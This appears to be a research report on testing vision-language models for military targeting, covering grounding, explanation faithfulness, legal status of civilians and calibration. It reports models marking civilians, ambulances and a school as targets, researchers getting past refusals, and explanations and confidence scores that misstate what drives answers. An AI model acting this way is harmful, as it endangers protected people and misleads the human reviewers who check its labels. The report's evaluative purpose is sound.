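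*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of details that models overlook. Each test image shows several similar objects and one that stands out, and the model has to pick from a list the features that make that object different, such as colour, size or orientation. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 89.2 out of 100 on simple computer-drawn grids but only 47.6 on natural photographs. Claude Sonnet scored 86.7 and 48.2.

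The title probably overstates this result. When Dahou and colleagues drew a red box around the odd object in the photographs, GPT-4o's score fell slightly, to 42.6. If the model had simply failed to notice the object, the box should have helped. More likely, it had trouble naming the difference using the terms on the list. A model that answers "colour" loses marks if the correct answer is "colour and pattern".

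Counting tests show more clearly that models overlook objects. Deng and colleagues asked eight open models to count cars, trucks, ships or storage tanks in cropped aerial photographs. Most models counted reliably up to about five objects, then undercounted by a growing margin as the number rose. In one crop with 33 small vehicles, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 10. Splitting that crop into smaller views and adding up the answers brought the total to 30. But the model also reported one or two objects on average in views that contained none. Splitting every scene finely would therefore miss fewer vehicles but report more that don't exist, so Deng and colleagues split a view only when the first count exceeds five.

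None of these tests covers the leading public models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the results can't establish whether those models have the same faults. The newest commercial models tested for invention are those in Asadi and colleagues' study, which used no overhead imagery. The newest tested for location and counting is GPT-5.4, which was still unreliable at both in the RRS-10K benchmark. The odd-one-out test used models from 2024, and the most direct experiments on false reasons used only open models.

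### The "blind strategist"

A system can also fail because one component misreads the image and another reasons correctly from that misreading. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, February 2026) gives a small example using drone-style clips from the video game Battlefield 6. It uses two Qwen3-VL and two Gemma 3 models, all compressed to run on a laptop.

Each of five scenarios had three objectives: a working tank, a truck and a wrecked tank. One copy of the model acted as a scout and described each image. Another copy, the commander, received only the three descriptions and chose where to send a single anti-tank drone. Barkley and colleagues ran the experiment twice, first with each model's own descriptions and then with accurate ones written by Qwen3-VL-8B.

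Gemma 3 12B chose the working tank in one of five scenarios when using its own descriptions and in all five when given accurate ones. GPT-4o graded its reasoning from the accurate descriptions at 9.8 out of 10. Barkley and colleagues call this model a "blind strategist". In one case, the scout reported a working T-64 as destroyed, and the commander based its reasoning on that report. An officer who read only the text could not have spotted the error.

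Five scenarios is a very small sample, and the reasoning task was easy. The commander's prompt stated that a working tank was the greatest threat, and objective A was the right answer in every scenario, so a program that always picked the first option would have scored perfectly. A separate visual recognition test of the same model is better evidence. The model recognised all 20 wrecked vehicles but also classified 12 of 20 working ones as destroyed. Both Qwen3-VL models chose correctly all five times, so the fault is not common to all small VLMs.

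Testers give a model the same facts once as a picture and once as text. A large gap between the results suggests that the model's errors come from how it reads the image. Both runs are needed because a model can also fail when given the facts as text. Gemma 3 4B chose wrongly in all five scenarios even with accurate descriptions, so a better camera would not have corrected its choices.

### Five tests for one answer

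Suppose a drone photographs a timber yard at 10 centimetres per pixel. A rocket launcher is parked beside a lorry loaded with logs. An analyst asks, "Where is the rocket launcher in this image?" and the model answers, "Next to the log lorry, near the trees." The answer is correct, so an error table would record a true positive. Five tests, illustrated here with invented results, show whether the answer depended on the launcher being in the image.

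The testers first send the same question with no image, then with a photograph of an empty field, without mentioning the change. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate in most categories than when they removed the image without saying so. Telling the model therefore understates how well it can answer without an image. In the example, the model replies to the first test that it has received no image, and to the second that the field is empty. It passes both, which shows that it uses the image in some way.

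Next, the testers edit out only the launcher and its shadow and fill the gap with bare ground. They also need control images, because editing software leaves traces that could themselves change the answer. One control is to pass the image through the editor without removing anything. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which used 500 image-and-text pairs, this changed 3.6 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 9.4 per cent when an object was removed. A second control is to alter an equal area elsewhere in the picture, which in *Believing Is Seeing* left the models' answers unchanged. Someone should also check every edited image, since the software sometimes removes the wrong thing. In the example, the model fails the test because it still answers "Next to the log lorry" after the launcher has been removed.

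The testers then return to the original photograph and ask a neutral question, "What vehicles does this image show?" The model answers "two lorries with long loads" and no longer mentions the launcher that the earlier question had hinted at. Leading questions do not always mislead, however. Barkley and colleagues told their models that a detector had found a tank and asked them to confirm or deny it, and both Qwen3-VL models correctly rejected all 15 false alarms.

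Testers should change only the hints in a question and keep its difficulty the same. Singla and colleagues compared ordinary questions with new ones written from the image alone, and accuracy fell from 65 to 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 61 to 33 per cent for GPT-5 mini. But the new questions were also harder, and human reviewers corrected 43 per cent of the reference answers, so the loss of hints explains only part of the drop, and the size of that part is unknown.

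Questions with negative wording need separate tests, because an analyst may ask which vehicles are *not* armoured. Han and colleagues built 22,464 test items with negated descriptions of aerial and satellite scenes. Accuracy fell across eight open models by an average of 8.6 per cent on questions about the image and 21.3 per cent on naming the type of scene. Models trained to reason at length did no better.

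For the fourth test, the model has to draw a box around the launcher. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), where M is the model's box and G is the ground-truth box:

IoU = area(M ∩ G) / area(M ∪ G)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. The true box in the example measures 80 by 30 pixels, or 2,400 pixels. The model's box is the same size but lies 20 pixels to one side, so the two share a strip of 80 by 10 pixels:

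IoU = 800 / (2,400 + 2,400 − 800) = 0.20

The model fails by a common pass mark of 0.5. The box is off by only two metres, but half of it covers the log lorry.

IoU penalises small position errors heavily when the object is small. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a car might measure 17 by 6 pixels, and a box shifted three pixels across the car's width scores 0.33, although the error is less than a metre. Testers should therefore also report the distance between the centres in metres, and whether the box touches a different object. A good box does not prove that the model used what is inside it, since the model can generate the label "launcher" first and then box a vehicle that fits. Testers need the editing test to check whether the model used the contents of the box.

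Last, the testers ask about objects that are not in the image. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) has simple templates for this, such as a yes-or-no question about whether any aircraft are visible and a question about how many there are, with "0" among the choices. Half of the absent objects should look like something in the image, since the models in PVFH-Bench did much worse on those. In the example, the model correctly answers "no" for an aircraft and a tank, but it answers "yes" for a bridge-laying vehicle, which also carries a long load on a lorry-like chassis.

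Adding an "unknown" option does not replace this test. When Lan and colleagues offered one and withheld the photograph, six of their seven models never chose it. Models can also choose such an option too often. In one aerial counting benchmark, Deng and colleagues found that "the image does not show the number" was the right answer to 5 of 1,226 questions, yet their models chose it for 18 to 57 per cent of the questions they tested.

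The example model evidently detected lorries with long loads and took the word "launcher" from the analyst, so its first answer was right because a launcher happened to be there. One image proves little about a model, so testers have to repeat the exercise on many independent scenes and report a rate for each test. Suppose the model finds the launcher in 190 of 200 photographs, and after the edit it still reports one in 57 of those 190. Then at least 30 per cent of its correct answers did not depend on the launcher, and its 95 per cent score is a poor guide to how it will perform at a timber yard with no launcher in it.

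### What a written explanation is worth

Most VLMs will explain an answer if asked, and the explanation often sounds like an analyst's notes: "The vehicle has launch tubes at the rear and a crew tent nearby." But the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, so it may not describe how the model reached that answer. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with an image and without one.

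*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* measured the gap by removing one object from each of about 5,300 image-and-text pairs. For each pair it recorded how far the probabilities of the K possible answers moved between the original picture (p) and the edited one (p′):

shift = ½ Σ_k |p_k − p′_k|

It also recorded whether the explanation mentioned the object. If explanations reflect what drives the answers, models should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift in the answer. Across eight open models, this correlation was weak, averaging 0.30 and 0.26 on the two datasets when the model answered before explaining, and 0.20 and 0.13 when it reasoned first. These figures somewhat understate the relationship, because a correlation with a yes/no variable seldom gets near 1. Still, the models sometimes failed to mention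 an object whose removal had strongly shifted the answer.

The models score much higher in the same experiment if a failure is counted only when the top answer changes and the explanation omits the object. They averaged 90 to 95 per cent by that measure, mainly because the top answer seldom changed. A buyer offered a "95 per cent faithful" model should ask how many answers changed in the test.

Heat maps of a model's attention, which show how strongly it weighted each part of the image, also do not establish whether an answer comes from the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which the attention map highlighted the right region but the text described it wrongly.

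A reviewer can still use the model's explanation as a list of things to check. If the model mentions launch tubes and a crew tent, the reviewer can zoom in on both. If the tubes aren't there, the reviewer has a reason to reject the label. Finding them gives the label some support, but doesn't show whether they influenced the model's answer. A tester can check that by editing out the tubes and seeing whether the answer changes.

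Better explanations will not necessarily close this gap. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a model describing a swing with a triangular roof at a spot where the aerial image shows no such object. The proposed training teaches models to correct such reasoning, and when the answer is already right, it changes only the reasoning. This should give reviewers fewer false leads, but an explanation can then match the image closely while the answer still comes from something other than the image.

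## Telling civilians and protected sites from military objectives

An accurate, well-grounded description can still omit the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful. A model can correctly detect and report a lorry, but the lorry's legal status depends on what people are using it for. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones and attack only the lawful ones. Wood (2025) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this rule protects soldiers who are surrendering or otherwise out of combat as well as civilians.

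Wood argues that the rule places a duty on combatants, so he rejects the common argument that autonomous weapons violate it because they cannot reliably tell targets from protected people. If he is right, a VLM that judges status badly is not unlawful in itself, but its users need to know how badly it judges status and in which situations.

### One object, two legal positions

The table lists six cases in which the same label can be correct for both a lawful target and a protected person or object. It simplifies the law. An attack on a lawful target must still comply with the other rules, including the rule on expected harm to civilians.

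| Correct label | Protected | Open to attack | What one image may not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | It carries flour to a bakery | It carries shells to a gun battery | The load under the tarpaulin |
| School beside a barracks | Pupils use it | Troops have moved in and fight from it | Who uses the building today |
| Medic | They treat the wounded of either side | They commit hostile acts outside their medical work | What they did a minute earlier |
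| Soldier on the ground | They are too badly wounded to fight | They are taking cover | Whether they can still fight |
| Civilian with a phone | They are calling their family | They are directing artillery fire, for as long as they do so | Who is at the other end of the call |
| Data centre | It hosts shops and banks | It runs military planning software | The work on its servers |

Data centres are hard to classify from images because their status can depend on what they are used for, which even a sharper photograph of the roof would not show. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) discusses strikes on Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. There is a serious case for treating a data centre as a military objective if it materially supports military intelligence or planning, but the public record does not establish that these facilities did.

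Legal status can also change faster than a targeting system updates. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes protected within seconds, even though the label "soldier" remains correct. A system that relies on a single frame from just before the surrender will get the soldier's current legal status wrong, even if the model interprets that frame perfectly.

Some protected people and objects carry a visible sign, such as a red cross or red crescent. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting algorithms should recognise these emblems, and cites the Israeli strike in April 2024 on a visibly marked convoy of the aid organisation World Central Kitchen. A painted sign may not show up on a thermal camera, so *A next-generation protective emblem*, by Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, examines markings that work at several frequencies. Emblem recognition is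 worth testing because it has a clear right answer. But the lack of an emblem is no evidence that someone is a lawful target, since most civilians never wear one.

### What Vals AI tested

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 models from eight developers three kinds of task:

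- **Drone images.** Jaff and Ozerov built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with 3D graphics software and filled it with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions, imitating attack, bomber and observation drones. According to Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026), they asked the models to identify military targets and draw boxes around them, and ran some tests on real combat footage.
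- **Battlefield survey.** Models worked through a long series of images and reported whether people were visible. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the dead and wounded.
- **Satellite images.** Models marked and ranked targets in real images of the part of Minab where the school stands beside a military complex.

Refusals were uncommon, and the researchers could usually get past them.

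Vals AI reports that, in the drone images, models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers", but its summary of findings gives no separate count for any of these groups. The percentages that Militarnyi reports are the share of responses that marked at least one target of any kind, so a response that boxed only a tank counts the same as one that boxed a medic. That share was 71 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it rose to 75 and 92 per cent respectively when the researchers framed the task differently.

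The word "often" establishes that the error happens, but calculating an error rate would require knowing how many civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers were visible, how many of each the model marked, and whether a careful person could have told them apart in the same computer-generated image.

A different problem with the survey task is that it asks only whether people are visible. After one simulated strike, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro noted in its reasoning that people were lying on the ground, then returned the message "human below". This answer was correct, but the task did not ask for the legally important fact that these people were probably dead or too badly hurt to fight, so a better model would have given the same report. If a weapon fires whenever someone is visible, nobody has judged that person's legal status.

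### The school in 32 trials

EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports results for four of the 14 models in the Minab test. The test used satellite images from 2024 and 2025 and ran each model 32 times with each of two framings of the task. The table gives counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | School marked, first framing | School marked, second framing |
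|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 of 32 (69%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 32 | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 of 32 | 13 of 32 (41%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 (34%) |

The two results for Opus 5.5 differ by a single trial. A result of 22 in 32 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 51 to 82 per cent, and a result of 0 in 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 per cent. These ranges describe how the models would answer in repeats of the same test. All 32 trials concern one school, so they provide very little evidence of how often a model would mark a different school beside a different base.

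It would also be a mistake to read the zeros as proof that OpenAI's models recognised the school. The rate at which a model marks the school is a product of two things:

P(school marked) = P(any target marked) × P(school marked | any target marked)

The first factor mostly reflects willingness to do the task, and only the second measures whether the model distinguishes the school from the base. NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language Israeli report, gives the first factor for two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one satellite target in 6 per cent of trials, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92 per cent. The older model therefore cannot have marked the school in more than 6 per cent of those trials, however poorly it recognised schools. If the 92 per cent covers the same trials as the table, about three quarters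 of the responses in which Opus 5.5 marked anything included the school.

Anthropic told TechCrunch that the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, EconoTimes reports. Safeguards that make a model refuse would reduce the first factor, as intended, but would not make the model better at telling a school from a barracks. An armed force that obtained a version without the refusals would be left with only the second factor.

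Vals AI says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real American military workflows, and did not ask the models to decide on strikes. EconoTimes reports that Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone carries. Vals AI also worried that people could use them to label battlefield footage for training other systems. A small detector on a drone could then learn a large model's mistakes about ambulances.

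The Minab result still bears on whether a VLM would have noticed that the site had changed. By 2024 the dividing wall and the play area had been there for years, yet Opus 5.5 marked the school in more than two thirds of trials. But the task was to find targets, which is a leading question at a site that does contain some. The same model might have answered "a school" if asked what the building was for. An armed force should test a VLM with that question before using it to check old target records. This is fairly urgent because US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

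### A simulation in which the labels come free

An earlier study, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), tested models' choices but not their perception. It used 90 text-only simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, the same model played all six fictional countries, which chose three actions per turn from a menu of 30 over 14 turns. The menu included strikes on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, and five civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

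| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 |

The rates look much lower when calculated per choice. Each simulation involves 252 choices, with six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns, so LLaMA 3.1 chose a civilian target about 1.4 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 about 0.4 per cent. The 1.4 per cent figure is more informative about a single recommendation, while the two-thirds figure for the same behaviour is more informative about a long campaign, in which even one strike on a hospital is unacceptable.

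LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 were the only two models that differed reliably in the number of civilian strikes, and no models differed reliably in dual-use strikes. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike a rough casualty figure based on past attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, which suggests that testing a single decision could miss a drift towards more harmful choices. Drinkall cautions that half the options on the menu were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the study had no human comparison.

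In law, a bridge is either a military objective at a given moment or it isn't, and calling it "dual-use" means only that someone has to find out which. A count of seventeen strikes on dual-use targets therefore doesn't show how many, if any, were lawful.

These results do not carry over to images, because the menu included each target's legal status. A model that picks "Civilian Hospital" has chosen badly despite being told the target is civilian, whereas a model that boxes an unmarked hospital in a satellite photograph may have failed to recognise it, and might never pick a hospital from a list. Conversely, a model that picks hospitals from a list might not box one in a photograph. Testers can distinguish bad choices from failures of recognition with the picture-and-text comparison that Barkley and colleagues used, provided the text names each building.

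### Building a test for legal status

Developers' safety tests do not fill this gap. According to the Opinio Juris post *Testing the Limits*, international law is not among the subjects companies use to decide whether a model is safe to sell. In one of the targeting tests Anthropic published in September 2026, models read simulated social media accounts and sorted people into targets of interest, close associates and background. The people belonged to fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata, so presumably nearly all of them would legally count as civilians. A perfect score would therefore not show that a model can tell who may lawfully be attacked.

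A proper test would score each protected class separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of images contains 900 fighting soldiers, 70 civilians, 20 surrendering or wounded soldiers and 10 medics. The model marks 880 of the fighting soldiers as targets, along with 7 civilians, 12 surrendering or wounded soldiers and 4 medics. Its overall accuracy is 95.7 per cent and its precision 97 per cent, yet it has marked 60 per cent of the surrendering or wounded soldiers. Each class also needs its own sample. By the rule of three, testers need about 300 independent scenes of surrender without a mistake to show that the model marks surrendering soldiers as targets in fewer than 1 per cent of such scenes.

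Look-alike pairs make the test harder by keeping the scene the same and changing only the detail that decides status, such as a soldier holding a rifle and the same soldier with raised hands, or an army lorry and an ambulance on the same chassis. The model gets credit only if both answers are right, so a model that marks everything as a target scores zero, although it would score 50 per cent if the images were graded singly. Pairs of civilian vehicles also matter because soldiers adapt to avoid detection. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that in 2023 a Ukrainian drone pilot predicted that Russian soldiers would start using civilian vehicles, which would endanger civilians.

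Some pairs should look identical. If one covered lorry carries flour and the other carries shells, the correct answer for both is "cannot tell from this image", and testers have to score it as correct. They can find such cases by showing the image alone to several trained analysts and keeping the images the analysts cannot classify. They should report results for these images separately from results for images that do contain the answer, because a useless model that always declines to answer would get all of them right.

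Sites whose use has changed need a separate test that varies the records as well as the images. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns of AI speeding outdated intelligence into decisions. To measure how much an old record sways a model, testers can show it a recent image of each site three times: with no map, with a current map and with an outdated one. If the model recognises 80 of 100 schools in former barracks without a map, 95 with a current map and 35 with an outdated one, the outdated map has reversed at least 45 of the correct identifications it made without a map. The test set should also include schools that have become command posts, because otherwise a model could score well by labelling every doubtful building civilian.

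A model may treat a building's absence from a no-strike list as permission to mark it as a target. To test for this, testers can remove some hospitals from the list without disclosing the change and count how many the model then marks. Testing the model on listed buildings is less useful because a simple distance check can catch those.

The Pentagon says it has added a "civilian environment layer" to Maven. During an Army exercise, the layer and an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent. The Opinio Juris post argues that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. Evaluators could test whether the layer improves accuracy by running the same sites with it on and off and counting the schools and clinics marked each time.

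## Confidence scores and the human reviewer

Most of the tests described so far evaluate a model by itself. On a targeting staff, a person sees the model's label, often with a confidence score beside it, and uses the score to decide how closely to look. A misleading score therefore weakens the human check.

As an invented example, suppose a model raises 200 false alarms. Analysts only glance at alerts with confidence scores of 90 per cent or more, and catch half of the false alarms among them. They study the remaining alerts and catch 95 per cent of the false alarms there. If 20 of the false alarms have high scores, the analysts miss 10 of those and 9 of the other 180, for a total of 19. If 120 have high scores, they miss 64. The model makes the same number of mistakes in both cases and the analysts are equally good, so the difference comes from how many false alarms have high scores.

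### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The hypothetical model in this table gives 200 labels at three confidence levels and is overconfident at all three.

| Stated confidence | Labels | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

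The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the N labels:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here it is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.5 percentage points.

Even an overconfident model can make fewer errors by abstaining, which means declining to answer when the evidence is too weak. If software withholds every label below 95 per cent, the invented model answers half the time and 20 per cent of its answers are wrong, compared with 28 per cent when it always answers. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, measured this trade-off for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 questions about short videos:

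| Minimum stated confidence | Questions answered | Answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 23.6% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% |

The last row contains one error in 52 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 10 per cent. In that row, five out of six questions also go back to the analysts, who may have wanted the model because they were short of time.

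A score can have a low calibration error and still not help an analyst choose which labels to check. If the invented model gave every label a score of 72 per cent, its ECE would be zero, since 72 per cent of its labels are right, but the scores would give the analyst no way to choose between them. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point. Testers therefore need a second measure, the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right label has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the scores separate right labels from wrong ones no better than chance.

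### Confidence in words and confidence from the model's probabilities

A confidence score can be either a number the user asks the model for, which it generates like any other text, or a value that software computes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. For a question with fixed options, the computed score is usually the probability of the chosen option.

In small models the computed score is often much better than the stated one at separating right answers from wrong ones. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B on 100 photographs of food, degraded to imitate a poor phone camera. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90 per cent in every condition, and its AUROC was usually near 0.5. The computed score's AUROC was usually above 0.9. In severe low light, accuracy fell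 from 99 to 22 per cent, but the stated score fell by only 3 points and the computed score by only 6. In *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), what seems to be the same model scored 60 per cent in severe low light, so the size of the drop in accuracy probably depends on the prompt or the scoring.

The second paper also covers models small enough to run on a drone. Storing the 2-billion-parameter model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points but lowered the AUROC of its computed score from 0.95 to 0.80. An accuracy test alone would have shown little difference between the full and compressed versions. With a threshold set on clean photographs, the compressed model gave wrong answers that scored above the threshold for 12 per cent of all images in severe glare. A compressed 7-billion-parameter model gave no such answers in any condition,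 though it answered only 39 per cent of the time in severe low light.

Computed scores can also be worthless. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a computed confidence of about 99.9 per cent on all 2,000 questions of one benchmark but answered only 55.6 per cent of them correctly. Because every answer had the same score, no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Suppliers do not always provide the token probabilities needed to compute scores, so a force that wants them should ask for access before it buys.

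Larger models' confidence scores are better on average, but not reliably. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question answering rather than image recognition. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence for most of its answers and was right about 82 per cent of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. In the usual form of this score, stating 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. On video questions where accuracy was low, *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's computed confidence was too high and Qwen2.5-72B's was more cautious.

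Developers can train a model to give better confidence scores. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model give one score for what it sees (v) and another for its reasoning (r), and combines them as 2vr / (v + r), so that scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence changed when its written description of the image was replaced with a different one. Confidence barely changed in about 40 per cent of cases for the original 4-billion-parameter model and in 82 to 90 per cent after the calibration training. It also did not systematically fall after the model wrote phrases such as "let me recheck". A model can achieve a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, even if its scores do not reflect the individual case. The tests used mathematics problems with pictures, so the result may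 not transfer fully to vehicles, but a reviewer needs a score that reflects the particular vehicle being identified.

### Confidence when the image is unclear

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added artificial fog to photographs and asked five small models to name a boxed object from four options. Random guessing would average 25 per cent. The table shows Qwen3-VL-2B's results on 300 of these photographs.

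| Visibility | Accuracy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 95% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% |

The distances are short because the scenes are shallow, with a median depth of about 14 metres. In the fog formula, only the ratio of distance to visibility matters, so a drone looking at a lorry two kilometres away could have the same problem when visibility falls to roughly two kilometres. Asking the model for a low confidence score when the image was unclear did not help, and at 1.95 metres its stated confidence rose to 96 per cent.

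Letting the model decline to answer worked better, but how often it did so depended on the wording. At 7.8 metres, it chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" 85 per cent of the time, but chose a plain "I don't know" only 53 per cent of the time when that was offered instead. Another model, SmolVLM2, chose the longer option for 96 per cent of the *clear* photographs, which would make it useless in practice.

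The "cannot tell" option failed almost completely with yes/no questions. When asked whether a boxed object in thick fog was, for instance, a truck, the four more confident models almost always answered "no" rather than "cannot tell". An analyst who asks "Is this a launcher?" on a hazy day could get a confident "no" that means only that the model can't see the object. Hidden objects cause similar trouble. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), no model exceeded 55 per cent on both the share of its abstentions that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

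A model's confidence should follow its accuracy, not the amount of visual evidence it receives. When Ortiz cut the number of video frames by about two thirds, Gemini's average stated confidence fell only from 83 to 80 per cent and its computed confidence rose slightly. A small fall was about right because the error rate rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent, though Ortiz considers the result a failure. Above the 0.71 threshold, the share of wrong answers stayed at about 9 per cent. The fog results are more worrying because accuracy collapsed but confidence did not. For such conditions, Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the image reaches the model.

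### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly. A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the system's recordings with what the crew had reported:

| | Crew's reports | System's recordings |
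|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Speed | Increasing, as in an attack | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner |
| Transponder | A military code linked to F-14 fighters | A civilian code |

The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that both civilian and military aircraft used. An operator had left the equipment pointed there after the airliner took off. The display gave altitude as a number without showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings. The captain, whose ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data.

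*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the case as algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound advice because it comes from a machine. According to the paper, Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The Navy's account suggests a less deliberate error, in which the system supplied correct measurements but people had to identify the aircraft from them and misread the data.

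The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 were the opposite failure. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British inquiry, the classification criteria were too broad, the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

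On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* that the crew was ordered to ready the launchers while the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate human decision.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that operators had learned to trust the software. It also pointed to the base rate, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Telling crews to trust the system less might have saved the Tornado but would have been wrong on the Vincennes. Training has to help people recognise when to trust the system.

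### Experiments on automation bias

In some experiments, civilians readily followed bad machine advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two studies of simulated decisions with an unreliable AI adviser. According to the University of California, Merced, whose researchers ran the studies, participants changed their minds in about two thirds of the cases when the AI disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to 50 per cent. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, hardly anyone picked one particular person as the terrorist without help, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had chosen that person.

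Such results may apply less to professionals than to participants with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that resembled their own work.

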